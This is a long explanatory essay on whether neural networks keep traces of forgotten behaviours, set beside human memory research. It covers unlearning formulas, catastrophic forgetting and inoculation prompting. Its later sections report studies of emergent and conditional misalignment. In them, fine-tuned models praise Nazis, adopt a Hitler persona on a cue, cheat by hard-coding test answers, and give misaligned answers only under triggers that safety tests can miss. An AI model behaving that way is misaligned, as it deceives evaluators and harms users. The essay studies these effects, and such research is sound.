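Luo and colleagues compared three learning rates, each about three times the one below it. The time until the behaviour was suppressed varied with 1 ÷ learning rate, as it would under a consistent push, while the time until the representations decayed varied with 1 ÷ (learning rate)², as it would under random drift. On this account, the old representations decay because each batch of examples pushes the weights in a slightly different direction and these differences accumulate, not because anything in the new data acts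 specifically against them.

Two further experiments support this. In one, the researchers stopped lowering a symbol's probability once it fell below about one three-thousandth of the most likely symbol's. The suppression levelled off, but the representations decayed on the same schedule as before. In the other, they pulled the weights gently towards their pretrained values throughout fine-tuning. Suppression continued as usual, and with a strong enough pull the representations survived the whole run. Weight decay, a common technique that pulls weights towards zero, could make the representations disappear sooner.

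At a low learning rate, a behaviour's trace therefore outlasts the behaviour for longer, even relative to the time that suppression takes. This fits Jain and colleagues' finding that abilities survived best under gentle fine-tuning. It also means that a developer can infer little from the number of training steps alone about whether a trace remains.

### A model that stops writing French

Random drift could matter less, or work faster, in a model of real language. To test this, Luo and colleagues trained a small language model on documents that switched randomly between English and French from one sentence to the next, then fine-tuned it on English alone.

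The model stopped producing French well before step 100. Until about step 100, its activations still distinguished a coherent French sentence from the same words in scrambled order, and a relevant French passage helped it predict the next English sentence as much as an English passage did. After that, both abilities deteriorated.

Relearning followed the same pattern. When the researchers resumed bilingual training from step 100, the model recovered its French almost at once. From step 1,000, it needed nearly as long as a model that had learned only English, so most of the savings had disappeared between steps 100 and 1,000. A thousand steps is about 33 million tokens, or 1% of what the model had processed in pretraining, so its French was available but unused for only a short time. The step-1,000 model and the English-only model both still learned French faster than an untrained network,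 because knowing English helps.

An English–Turkish model gave similar results, although those languages have much less in common. But the researchers fine-tuned each bilingual model only once per language. They also fine-tuned two larger programming models to use a single formatting style, and found the separation between suppression and loss only in some cases. The order of events may be fairly general, but the step counts are specific to this model and its settings.

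### Forgetting that reverses itself

In these experiments, the old behaviour returned only after the researchers deleted neurons or retrained the model. Palit and colleagues studied the case mentioned earlier, in which old facts disappear and then partly return even though the model trains only on new ones.

The researchers first taught a model six facts, such as birthplace and employer, about each person in two groups of 2,000 invented people. They had split the possible answers at random into two halves, and took group A's answers from the first half and group B's from the second. If Boston was in the first half, for example, only people in group A could come from Boston. The model then trained on 500 new people whose answers came from B's half. Recall of the facts about A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly recovered as it learned them, and then slowly eroded.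 Recall of the facts about B hardly declined. When the new answers came from both halves, recall of both groups declined slowly and steadily.

To explain this, Palit and colleagues built a small associative memory with two layers. Each fact has a key, which combines a part common to all facts with a part of its own:

key = √α × shared part + √(1 − α) × individual part

The number α sets how similar the keys are. At 0.5, any two keys overlap by about 0.5. The keys for the biographies overlap because the text gives every person's birthplace in similar wording. An update for one new fact therefore also changes the activations for every old fact.

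Early in training, every new fact pushes the weights towards making answers from B's half more likely. These updates add up and shift the activations for all facts in the same direction. The changes specific to each new fact build up much more slowly. With 128 new facts and α at 0.5, a fact's own error affects its activations with a weight of 1/128 (about 0.008), while the part the errors share affects all the facts with a weight of 0.5. The shared shift soon makes answers from B's half rank highest for facts about A as well. Even at the lowest point, though, the correct answer for most facts about A still ranks first among the answers in A's half.

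The recovery depends on normalisation, a standard operation in language models that rescales a set of activations to a fixed length. Suppose the part that identifies an old fact has length 1, and the shared shift, at right angles to it, has grown to length 2. Together they have length √5, so after rescaling to length 1 the identifying part is 0.45 and the shift 0.89. If the shift later shrinks to 0.5, the rescaled identifying part rises to 0.89 and the shift falls to 0.45, even though the identifying part had length 1 before rescaling in both cases.

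The shift shrinks because it eventually gets in the way of the new facts too. Palit and colleagues derive an equation for its growth, which has the same sign as:

(length of individual part × shared margin) − (length of shift × individual margin)

A margin is how much more one part of the activations adds to the score of the correct new answer than to that of the model's current prediction. At first, the shared margin is positive because the shift moves predictions into the correct half, and the individual margin is negative because the model's guesses about the new people are wrong. Both terms make the shift grow. Once all the predictions are in the correct half, the shared margin falls to about zero. When the model has learned the individual answers, the individual margin turns positive and the whole expression becomes negative, so further training on the new facts reduces the shift.

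So collapse followed by recovery requires keys with a shared part, new answers concentrated in one region, and normalisation. When the keys overlapped little, or the new answers came from both halves, the small memory only forgot gradually. Without normalisation, it collapsed and never recovered. In the full model, subtracting the average change in the scores of A's answers removed the collapse and left only the slow erosion.

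That erosion comes from changes specific to each old fact, whose activations drift towards the answers of the new facts with the most similar keys. Luo and colleagues instead attribute slow loss to random noise. Halving the learning rate could help to separate these explanations, because it should quadruple the time until a fact is lost if the cause is noise, but only about double it if the cause is steady drift towards the new answers. Both might contribute, in proportions that depend on the data.

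### Removing one direction from each update

The biographies were designed to produce a collapse, so Palit and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 1B, an openly available language model with about a billion weights. They tracked 422 facts the model already knew and fine-tuned it on new facts that shared no answers with the old ones. Some runs used invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities, citizenships and languages. Others used real products whose manufacturers the model didn't know.

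Recall of the old facts collapsed in both cases but recovered only with the invented people. The researchers think this is because a product's name gives a clue to its maker. A car model suggests a carmaker, so the shared shift remains useful and training never reverses it. Random facts give no such clue, so the model has to learn each one individually. But the two sets of facts also differ in other ways, and the researchers tested only one pretrained model.

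The researchers then looked for the old facts in the weights. The total update to a weight matrix is a sum of key–value products, as in the simple memory described earlier. Subtracting the largest key–value product from the update to every weight matrix in the model's main layers restored most of the old facts, including those that training on products had never brought back. Subtracting a random key–value product of the same size made no difference.

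The edit also removed some of the new knowledge, but it seems to have done more than undo part of the fine-tuning. Once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than the unedited model had at the point in training when it knew as many new ones. In Tulving and Pearlstone's terms, most of the lost facts were still available, and the edit made them accessible.

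### Lost access in people

Psychologists also distinguish lost access from lost storage when they explain interference, in which learning one thing makes another harder to recall. Palit and colleagues cite a 1968 study by Leo Postman, Karen Stark and Janet Fraser, who found that suppressed associations return once the interfering learning stops. In retrieval-induced forgetting, people who practise recalling some items from a list become worse at recalling the others. Studying the list again removes the effect, even after three rounds of practice, which suggests that the other items were temporarily less accessible. But studying the list can also reteach items that people had lost, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

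The known mechanisms differ between people and networks. In Postman's study, the old associations returned after the interfering learning had stopped, whereas in Palit's model the old facts return while it continues, because learning the new facts makes the shared shift a hindrance. That explanation depends on normalisation and on updates that move all the old facts together, and the researchers tested it only in networks. From interference theory, we would expect a network to still store some forgotten facts, but we wouldn't expect them to return when the new facts are arbitrary and stay hidden when the new facts follow a pattern.

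### The stability gap

The usual remedy for catastrophic forgetting is to replay old examples during the new training. Rijksuniversiteit Groningen's *Vergeetachtig neuraal netwerk laat zien hoe mensen leren* (2026), a Dutch news article, compares this to a student continuing French lessons while learning Spanish. By the end of training, the network can usually do both tasks. But researchers who measured its performance throughout found that it got worse at the old task soon after starting the new one, despite the replay, and then recovered. They call this dip the stability gap.

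In the lecture *Forgetting in Brains and Machines*, van de Ven (2026) reports that the gap in performance on the first task appears even when the network trains on all the old data alongside the new, so more replay doesn't solve the problem. The network does have room for both tasks. If researchers move its weights in a straight line from their values after the first task to values that suit both, performance on the first task doesn't drop at any point. Gradient descent takes a different route, so van de Ven thinks the remedy is to change how networks update their weights.

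Like the collapse in Palit's experiments, the gap is an early drop in performance that later reverses. But here the network still trains on the old examples, so it may simply be relearning what it lost. Its recovery is therefore weaker evidence that a trace of the old learning survived than a recovery without replay would be.

Researchers in Groningen and Leuven have asked whether people also forget temporarily when they start to learn something new. In a November 2026 article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, they proposed that the stability gap could help explain human learning, and they searched earlier research for signs of one. In a direct test that van de Ven outlined in March 2026, people first learn one task well and then practise it together with a new one. The researchers test the old task before the new one begins, soon afterwards, and at the end. A stability gap would appear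 as a dip in performance on the middle test. Van de Ven still described whether people show such a dip as an open question, and Rijksuniversiteit Groningen's project on the subject, *Temporary Forgetting*, runs until 2029.

People do have another kind of temporary lapse. Northwestern University's *Forgetting may be a crucial step to remembering later* (2024) describes a study by Wright and Ning in which memory lapsed after training and then returned. Because those lapses follow the original training, they don't show that starting a new task disrupts an old one.

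## Whether a single memory can be located and removed

Probing and retraining can show that a network has kept something of an old behaviour, but not which weights hold it or whether it could be removed without damaging the rest of the network. The psychologist Karl Lashley had the same problem with animals. He spent decades removing pieces of cortex and never found one that held a particular memory, as the researcher Jea Kwon recounts in the blog post *A Structural View of AI Engrams*. Neuroscientists can now work on the individual cells that were active during learning, and Kwon's group has turned the neuroscientists' criteria for an engram into a formula for networks.

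### How neuroscientists find an engram

Strong activity in a neuron switches on certain genes, including Fos and Arc. *Roles and Transcriptional Responses of Inhibitory Neurons in Learning and Memory* (Giorgi and Marinelli, 2021) describes how researchers use this to tag the cells involved in a memory. They attach the stretch of DNA that switches on one of these genes to another gene of their choice, so that neurons active while the animal learns make an extra protein. The protein can be a visible label, or it can be light-sensitive, which lets the researchers activate or silence the same neurons later by shining light into the brain.

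Suppose a mouse gets a shock in a box while this system is running. If shining light on the tagged neurons later makes the mouse freeze in a different, harmless box, activating them is enough to trigger the fear. If silencing them stops the mouse from freezing in the original box, the fear depends on them.

Researchers tag the cells during learning because they can't know in advance which ones will store a memory. Neurons compete to join the engram, and the most excitable ones at that moment tend to win. According to Giorgi and Marinelli, a stronger memory has more and larger contact points between its neurons, but not more neurons.

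The method also revealed silent engrams. If researchers block protein production after a mouse learns, the mouse later shows no sign of the memory when it returns to the place where it learned, but shining light on the tagged neurons still makes it recall the memory. These neurons have lost the extra contact points and strong connections that learning produced, but they are still wired to one another. Giorgi and Marinelli conclude that strong connections are necessary for forming and retrieving a memory but may not be for storing it. In Tulving and Pearlstone's terms, the memory is available, but no natural cue can retrieve it.

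The closest thing to removing a single memory is a 2015 experiment by Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues, which Kwon describes in the blog post. They used light to shrink only the contact points that had grown while an animal learned a movement. The animal lost that skill but kept another that depended on the same brain area. Even so, Salehjahromi and colleagues judge that nobody can yet delete one memory from a person, a rodent or a language model without changing related knowledge. The experiment doesn't contradict this, because a separate skill can survive an intervention that damages closely related memories.

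### Four criteria for an engram

In *AI Engram*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) take four criteria from this research. They are as follows, with a network that recognises cats as the example.

| Criterion | What the engram for "cat" must do |
|---|---|
| Specificity | Have no effect on how the network processes other images |
| Reactivation | Reproduce the internal state that cats normally cause |
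| Sufficiency | Give the ability to recognise cats to a network that lacks it |
| Necessity | Take that ability away when someone removes the engram |

Biologists often use a less demanding standard. Guskjolen and Cembrowski write that cells typically count as part of an engram if they meet at least two of four conditions: they were active during learning, learning caused lasting physical changes in them, they become active again at retrieval, and retrieval either requires them or follows from activating them. They add that even this may be too rigid a picture of how brains store memories. But unlike Kwon's list, theirs includes the condition that learning must have changed the engram.

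### The criteria as a formula

The method works on one layer of a network at a time. The researcher picks target examples, such as photos of cats, and reference examples, such as photos of other things. The aim is to split off a part of the layer's weights W, written W+, that responds to the target examples just as W does and doesn't respond to the reference examples at all. Kwon and colleagues derive this estimate:

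W+ = W × S+ × (S+ + S−)†

To get S+, the researcher runs the target examples through the network and records the layer's input for each one. Multiplying every number in an input by every number in the same input gives a square grid, and S+ is the sum of these grids. S+ describes which directions of the input space the target examples use, and how strongly. S− is the same sum for the reference examples. Both are covariances, except that the average is not subtracted first.

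The symbol † stands for the pseudoinverse, which undoes multiplication by a grid, just as dividing by 5 undoes multiplying by 5. It ignores directions that no example uses. S+ × (S+ + S−)† acts as a filter that passes on the target examples' share of each direction. The whole calculation takes one pass through the examples and no gradient descent.

The two-key memory from earlier makes a convenient test, because its contents are known. With both pairs stored at strength 1, its weights are (0.4, −0.8). Let the first key, (1, 0), be the target and the second, (0.6, 0.8), the reference. The grids, written row by row, are:

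S+ = [1, 0; 0, 0]

S− = [0.36, 0.48; 0.48, 0.64]

(S+ + S−)† = [1, −0.75; −0.75, 2.125]

Multiplying S+ by the last grid gives the filter [1, −0.75; 0, 0]. Applied to the weights, it gives W+ = (0.4, −0.3).

| Weights | Response to target (1, 0) | Response to reference (0.6, 0.8) | Response to (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original memory: (0.4, −0.8) | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Isolated part W+: (0.4, −0.3) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |
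| After subtracting W+: (0, −0.5) | 0 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| Control that never stored the first pair: (−0.6, −0.8) | −0.6 | −1.0 | 0 |

The isolated part produces the whole target response on its own and has no effect on the reference. Subtracting it reduces the target response from 0.4 to 0 and leaves the reference response at −0.4.

Storing the first pair added (1, 0) to the weights, but the formula subtracts (0.4, −0.3), so the edited memory differs from the control, which never learned the first pair. For the cue (0.8, −0.6), the edited memory returns 0.3, while the control returns 0. Someone who tested only the target and the reference would think the removal was complete.

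The formula also isolates a component when there is no memory to find, because the filter depends only on the inputs, not on what the network learned about them. Applied to the control, it isolates (−0.6, 0.45). Subtracting this changes the target response from −0.6 to 0 and leaves the reference response at −1.0. A component with the right algebraic properties is therefore evidence of a memory only if the network first shows an ability that a control lacks.

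### Why the separation is usually approximate

The example separates cleanly because it has two dimensions and only one reference input, which leaves a direction that the reference doesn't use. If we add (0.8, −0.6) as a second reference input, the only weights that give zero response to both references are (0, 0), and the formula gives a compromise, W+ = (0.2, 0). Subtracting it lowers the target response only from 0.4 to 0.2. It also changes the reference responses, from −0.4 to −0.52 and from 0.8 to 0.64.

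The target response halves because the target input has as much squared length along the direction (1, 0) as the two references combined, so the filter gives it half the weight in that direction. A researcher can multiply W+ by an edit strength, α, before subtracting it. Setting α = 2 brings the target response to 0 but moves the reference responses further, to −0.64 and 0.48.

Real layers process thousands of overlapping inputs, so some compromise of this sort is normal. Kwon and colleagues measured the resulting loss of accuracy on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos whose 100 classes form 20 groups of five similar ones. When they removed one class, accuracy on the other classes in its group fell by 0.80 percentage points on average, and accuracy on classes in other groups hardly changed. Within a group, the loss grew smoothly with the similarity between classes. The small size of these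 losses suggests that layers with many dimensions usually have enough room to keep classes mostly apart.

### Removing classes and facts

The best way to judge a removal is to compare the edited network with one retrained from scratch without the target examples. Kwon and colleagues scored each edited classifier by how closely its accuracy matched the retrained network's on the removed class, the other training images and the test images. A score of 1 means a perfect match.

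On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the researchers' method scored 0.984 at its best edit strength, 0.6. The best of six other removal methods scored 0.956, and two retrained networks with different random seeds scored 0.999 against each other. On CIFAR-100 the lead narrowed to 0.983 against 0.980. The researchers chose the edit strength and the other methods' settings by comparing the results with a retrained network, which a developer who wants to avoid retraining wouldn't have.

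They also measured how distinctly the network's activations separated the removed class from the others. On CIFAR-10, the retrained network scored 0.410. At the edit strength that gave the best match in accuracy, the edited network scored 0.611, so its activations still separated the removed class more clearly than those of a network that had never learned it. At full strength the figure was 0.379, much closer to the retrained network, but the accuracy score dropped to 0.930.

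They also taught a language model with about a billion weights, Llama-3.2-1B, a set of facts about invented authors and then removed a tenth of those facts. One measure was how much of the removed text the model could still reproduce word for word, scaled so that the model before removal scores 1 and a model that never learned those facts scores 0. The formula lowered this score to 0.028, while the best of eight methods based on gradient descent reached 0.095. Those methods also needed about thirty times as much computation.

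The formula did worse on privacy, which measures how hard it is to distinguish the edited model from one that never learned the facts, based on the probabilities each gives to the removed text. It scored 0.645 out of 1, while the best alternative scored 0.955. The removal left a detectable difference, but the score doesn't show whether the edited model gave the removed text too high or too low a probability.

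Kwon and colleagues don't report retraining any edited network to test for savings, so their results show that the method stops a behaviour but not that it erases what was stored. Their evidence for sufficiency is also weak. They added components as well as removing them, for instance to make a face-generating network put glasses on people, but that network had already learned what glasses look like.

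### The assumption about starting weights

The full formula applies to the change in the weights during learning (the final weights minus the starting weights). This fits Kwon's proposal in the blog post that a memory, if it is something stored, must be in that change. In practice, Kwon and colleagues set the starting weights to zero, arguing that a network starts from random numbers with no useful structure.

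That is a reasonable simplification for a classifier trained from scratch. It is much harder to defend for Llama, whose starting weights for this experiment already contained knowledge of English and a great deal else, learned before it was trained on the invented authors.

When the researchers used the actual change in weights, the measure of text the model could still reproduce rose from 0.028 to 0.617, and an overall score for forgetting, general ability and privacy fell from 0.818 to 0.446. They explain that editing one layer changes the inputs to the next, so the response each later layer should give keeps shifting. Calculating that response correctly would mean working through the layers in sequence, which they consider too much computation. With starting weights of zero, every layer only has to give no response to the target, whatever its input.

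So the method works when it silences the response, but works badly when it tries to reverse the learning. Kwon and colleagues accept that they identify a separable part of the finished network and don't reconstruct what training changed. They still call it an engram because they think it meets their four criteria. They would also have a case under Guskjolen and Cembrowski's list, which requires only two of its four conditions. But a component that mixes pretraining with fine-tuning is a poor candidate for the trace of one particular lesson.

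### A strong effect is not proof of storage

Kwon and colleagues also investigated which of Llama's weights matter most by applying the formula to only some kinds at a time. Query and key weights determine which earlier words the model draws on, and gate weights control how strongly signals pass through part of each layer.

| Weights edited | Overall score | Removed text still reproduced |
|---|---|---|
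| All | 0.819 | 0.028 |
| Query, key and gate | 0.819 | 0.076 |
| Query and key | 0.510 | 0.554 |
| All except query, key and gate | 0.238 | 0.505 |

They conclude that the removed facts are stored in the query, key and gate weights. Salehjahromi and colleagues warn against this kind of inference, because a component with a strong causal effect may be one important step in a process spread across the network. They don't test this, but it could apply here. If an edit to the query and key weights stops the model from connecting an author's name with the question, the model can't give the answer, even if the answer is still stored elsewhere.

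In the simplest case, a network multiplies every stored answer by a single number, g, which is 1. Setting g to 0 removes all the answers from the output, and setting it back to 1 restores them. Three tests would show that g doesn't store the answers itself. In a control network that never learned the answers, g would also be 1. Copying g into the control wouldn't give it any answers, and retraining the edited network would recover all of them after adjusting only g.

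Kwon's figures are also evidence against a single storage site. Editing everything except the query, key and gate weights still halved the amount of text the model could reproduce. Salehjahromi and colleagues cite earlier work by Meng and colleagues that found two influential points when a language model recalls a fact, one in the middle layers as it processes the subject and one near the output. Either point could store the information or just pass it along.

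Blocking protein production stops a mouse from recalling a memory without removing it, leaving what is called a silent engram. Similarly, if a developer only needs a chatbot to stop repeating someone's address, it may be enough to change any component that has a strong and specific effect on that output, but this isn't enough if the developer has promised that the address is gone.

### A record of when something was learned

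The opposite mistake is also possible, since a network can contain information that has no known effect on what it does. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a language model on six sets of questions and answers, one after another. Each set was about different famous people, who were given random names so that the model couldn't use what it already knew. The researchers then asked the model a new kind of question about each name and recorded its activations.

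The average activations for the six sets lay roughly along a line, in the order of training. A probe could tell names in the first set from names in the last with more than 90% accuracy, even for names left out of the probe's training. When the researchers mixed the six sets from the start, probes did no better than chance. Differences in activation size or model confidence couldn't fully explain the result, and its cause is unknown.

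Training the model on one of the old sets again moved that set to the recent end of the line. Training on a set for longer also moved it that way, so the line reflects how much the model trained on a set as well as when. After 30 more passes through all the sets mixed together, the probe's accuracy dropped to about 63%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that gradient descent creates no pressure to remove a distinction that does no harm.

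This is a lasting effect of training, but it isn't the trace of a single example. In a separate test, every name appeared in two stages of training, with different questions in each. Probes could identify which stage had contained a particular question only about 60% of the time, and mixed training eliminated even that. A fine-tuned model could report when it had learned a name with about 80% accuracy, but the researchers don't claim that models ordinarily use this information. The information still complicates removal, because an edit that deletes what a model knows about a person might leave signs that the model had recently trained on that person's name.

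### Giving each episode its own weights

A memory is much easier to find if the developer decides in advance where to store it. In *Memorization and Knowledge Injection in Gated LLMs*, Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025) add a separate set of weights, called an adapter, to a language model for each event it has to remember. In *Statistical mechanics of episodic memory in LLMs*, Stepanyants, Pan and colleagues (2026) work out how much one adapter can hold. They compare the original model to the neocortex and each adapter to an engram in the hippocampus.

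The original weights W0 stay fixed, and the adapter adds the product of two narrow grids, U and V:

W = W0 + U × Vᵀ

The raised T means that the rows and columns of V are swapped. In most of the experiments, V reduces the layer's whole input to two numbers, and U turns those into a correction to the layer's output. This takes very few weights. In one test, each adapter used 4,400 weights to store the first 600 tokens of a Wikipedia article about an event after the model's original training.

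Adapters can be this small because the model already predicts much of the text. Using those predictions, an adapter could store about three to five tokens for each output number it was allowed to change, compared with about 0.8 without them. The more strongly the model favoured a wrong token, the stronger the adapter's internal signal had to be. An adapter therefore stores corrections to one particular model rather than a copy of the article. It would be useless in an untrained network, so whether an engram is sufficient for a memory depends on the network that receives it.

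Removal is much easier than with Kwon's method, because without the adapter the model has exactly its original weights, which hold no trace of the episode. Specificity is the harder criterion to meet. Stepanyants and colleagues trained each adapter only on its own article, and the model wrote nonsense when it strayed from that text. To limit such interference between episodes, Pan's group uses a gate that switches on the adapter most relevant to the current cue. If the gate chose the wrong adapter, the model could not recall the right episode, even though it would still be stored.

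A developer can also merge an adapter into the original weights, which Stepanyants and colleagues liken to the gradual transfer of memories from the hippocampus to the neocortex. Anyone who has kept a copy of the adapter's matrices U and V can undo the merger exactly by subtracting their product. After further training, this subtraction is no longer guaranteed to remove all of the adapter's effects, because later changes to the weights may depend on what the adapter added.

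## Whether a behaviour depends on the cue it was learned with

The right prompt may bring out a behaviour even if nobody can say which weights hold it. Psychologists have worked out in some detail which cues bring back a human memory, and their findings suggest which prompts should revive a behaviour that a network learned in a particular context.

### Encoding specificity

In 1973, Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson had people study pairs of words such as "ground" and "COLD", and told them to remember the word in capitals. "Ground" makes few people think of "cold". Later, the experimenters showed them words more strongly associated with the studied words, such as "hot", and asked them to write down whatever came to mind. They wrote down about three quarters of the studied words, but when they looked through their answers for words they had studied, they recognised only 24% of the ones they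 had written down. When they were then given the original cues, they recalled 63% of the studied words.

People failed to recognise words that they could recall minutes later. This is hard to explain if a memory has a single strength, because seeing "cold" should then have been the best reminder of "cold". Tulving and Thomson concluded that a cue works only if it fits what the person stored when they studied the word. They called this the encoding specificity principle. Someone who studies "cold" beside "ground" may think of frozen earth, and "hot" doesn't remind them of that.

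### Distinctive and overloaded cues

It is tempting to conclude that the more closely a cue matches the stored memory, the better it works. The psychologist James Nairne argued in 2002 that this is wrong, because a cue must also distinguish the memory from others. A simple version of the argument is:

chance of recall = match with the target ÷ sum of the matches with all candidates

Suppose a cue matches the target by 0.4 and each of four other memories by 0.1. The chance of recalling the target is 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 50%. A fuller cue matches the target by 0.8 but each of the other four by 0.6, so the chance falls to 0.8 ÷ 3.2, or 25%. Likewise, the two-key memory described earlier returned more of the first value when the cue matched the first key less well but didn't overlap with the second.

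A cue also becomes less useful for retrieving any one item as people attach more items to it, which psychologists call cue overload. ACT-R, a widely used model of human memory, subtracts the natural logarithm of the number of items from the strength of each link, so each doubling of that number weakens every link by 0.69. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* cites a 1977 experiment in which people studied pairs of items. When each item belonged to two pairs instead of one, people recognised fewer of the studied pairs (90%, down from 98%) and wrongly accepted more of the false pairs (7%, up from 3%).

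### The divers

The most famous evidence for context as a cue is a 1975 experiment by Duncan Godden and Alan Baddeley, in which divers heard lists of 36 words on land or under water. Divers who had learned on land recalled an average of 13.5 words there and 8.6 under water. Those who had learned under water recalled 11.4 there and 8.4 on land. When Godden and Baddeley tested recognition instead of recall in 1980, changing the place made no difference. Jaap Murre repeated the recall experiment in 2021 and did not find an advantage for recalling words in the place where they were learned.

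A 2001 meta-analysis by Steven Smith and Edward Vela found that returning people to the place where they learned something improves their memory slightly on average. Cue overload may be one reason the effect is small: the sea was present for every word on the list, so it isn't specific to any of them. For people, surroundings are a much weaker cue than a word studied alongside the target.

### Changing a network's cue in steps

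To test whether a network's behaviour depends on its cue, an experimenter trains the behaviour in one context and then tries prompts that resemble that context to different degrees. *How to train your model organism* (2026) recommends measuring how often the behaviour appears with and without the trigger. If it appears often in both cases, the model has learned the behaviour but not its dependence on the cue. The matched control described earlier should also get every prompt, because some prompts are direct requests for the behaviour. To test whether the cue's wording or its meaning matters, the experimenter can use paraphrases, which keep the meaning but change the wording, and negations, which reverse the meaning but keep most of the wording.

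*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports several tests of this kind on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. Of these, 20% were for fish dishes and contained poison, and the rest were harmless and had no fish. The researchers then tested the model with questions that didn't ask for recipes. It gave no harmful answers to the usual test questions, such as how to make a quick buck. But 4.3% of its answers were harmful when the question was about making a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% were harmful when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

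In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. With 20% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to 22.3% of general questions when the prompt included an instruction to format them as a Python string. Without that instruction, the rate stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code. A safety test that left out the formatting instruction would therefore have missed nearly all of the misaligned answers.

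### Inoculation prompting

Some developers deliberately make a behaviour depend on a cue. They can use inoculation prompting when a training set teaches a model something unwanted along with something useful. The training examples include an instruction to show the unwanted trait, which the developer leaves out when people use the model. Two groups published the method in October 2025.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions with answers written in Spanish and in capitals. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered new questions in English if the instruction was absent, though often still in capitals. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on programs that cheated by hard-coding the answer to a visible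 test. A model whose training prompts asked for such programs later cheated less, and wrote more correct programs, than one whose prompts did not.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. This fits how gradient descent works, since it changes the model less when the model already expects a word. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions which brought out the trait more strongly before training usually suppressed it better afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases they tested. The fifth allowed no useful comparison because none of the instructions made the untrained model cheat. In a comment on the announcement, *Inoculation prompting*, a member of that project proposed a stronger version of the explanation, in which the instruction makes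 the model behave worse than the training examples, so training no longer reinforces bad behaviour.

The meaning of the instruction mattered in both groups' tests. When Tan and colleagues removed the mention of errors from an effective prompt about insecure code but kept the rest of the wording, the prompt no longer prevented emergent misalignment. They also trained a model to speak Spanish when told "You are Bob", and afterwards that sentence worked as an inoculation against Spanish. The sentence is unrelated to language, so its effect must have come from the earlier training. A similar test with "Alice" and capital letters worked less well.

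*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, a reply by two of Tan's co-authors, Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke, proposes a simpler explanation for part of the effect. Any phrase that appears in every training example can become a cue for everything the examples teach. In one of their experiments, they trained with a fixed, irrelevant prompt, and both wanted and unwanted traits were suppressed when they removed it. Using thousands of rephrasings of the inoculation prompt restored the wanted trait, but in most of their setups it also increased the unwanted one. Suppression varied greatly between setups, and irrelevant prompts even helped the Spanish and capitals to generalise. They used one random seed per condition, so the smaller differences may be noise.

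### The training prompt as a switch

If an inoculated model hasn't learned the trait, restoring the training prompt should have no more effect than it would on any other model. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with a small set of answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, each following the same unusual formatting instruction. Models given ordinary training on these examples called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when a question included that formatting.

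The researchers then trained ten models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven were successfully inoculated, giving Hitler's name at most 1% of the time without the instruction but almost every time with it. Models trained without the instruction showed no consistent change when given the same prompts. So the inoculated models had learned the persona, and the instruction now triggered it. In Tulving and Pearlstone's terms, the persona was available but inaccessible without the cue.

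Inoculation may still prevent some learning. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that some of the protection against emergent misalignment remained even when the inoculation prompt was present during testing, which wouldn't happen if the prompt simply turned the misalignment on and off. Inoculation can also suppress a bad answer without producing a good one. In *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy*, models inoculated against agreeing with false claims rarely corrected them.

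Developers can weaken the cue's effect with further training. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), one pass through fewer than 200 examples generated by the model itself stopped the inoculation phrase and its close paraphrases from triggering the behaviour. Some prompts that were more adversarial still brought it back strongly.

### How far the cue spreads

A behaviour learned with one prompt often appears with other prompts too. In Dubiński's experiments, "When roleplaying, be funny!" brought out the Hitler persona, and so did "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which has the opposite meaning. But among models that differed only in random seed, the request to be funny produced the persona 0% of the time in some and 90% in others. With another inoculation prompt, about giving the answer of a well-known 20th-century person, only prompts very close to the original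 brought out the persona.

An innocent prompt can also be a cue. The researchers inoculated GPT-4.1 against emergent misalignment from insecure code by telling it during training that it was malicious and evil. Afterwards, it gave misaligned answers when told that it was a direct, honest assistant. Neither the original model nor one trained on secure code did so, so the prompt alone was not responsible.

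A new word might be a safer cue because users are unlikely to type it by accident, but other prompts can still trigger the behaviour. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a special quarantine token, but misaligned behaviour often still appeared when the prompt containing it was reworded or negated, or when ordinary synonyms replaced the token. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) had more success with a trained label. In one model, none of 1,040 typed prompts fully reproduced the activations that the label produced. No typed prompt revived much of the trait on one set of cheating tasks, but on a programming benchmark, plain descriptions of the cheat revived much of it in two of the three models.

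Nairne's argument suggests a different remedy, which is to teach the model which prompts don't go with the trait. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) kept the inoculation prompt on examples with the unwanted trait and put varied, harmless prompts on a small set of examples without it. Only 5% of the examples lacked the trait, so the researchers repeated these until they made up a quarter of the training. In all six setups, the trait appeared less often under prompts that didn't ask for it than after ordinary inoculation. Many different harmless prompts generally worked better than one.

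The group also trained models to show the trait only when the inoculation prompt came with a particular password, and included wrong passwords among the clean examples. They tested nine wrong passwords and three altered versions of the right one. Even the most effective of these brought out much less of the trait than the right password did. The right password alone and the inoculation prompt alone were also much less effective. How far a cue's effect spreads to similar cues therefore depends partly on the contrasts in the training data, as we would expect if distinctiveness matters in networks too.

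### Prompts that restore lost abilities

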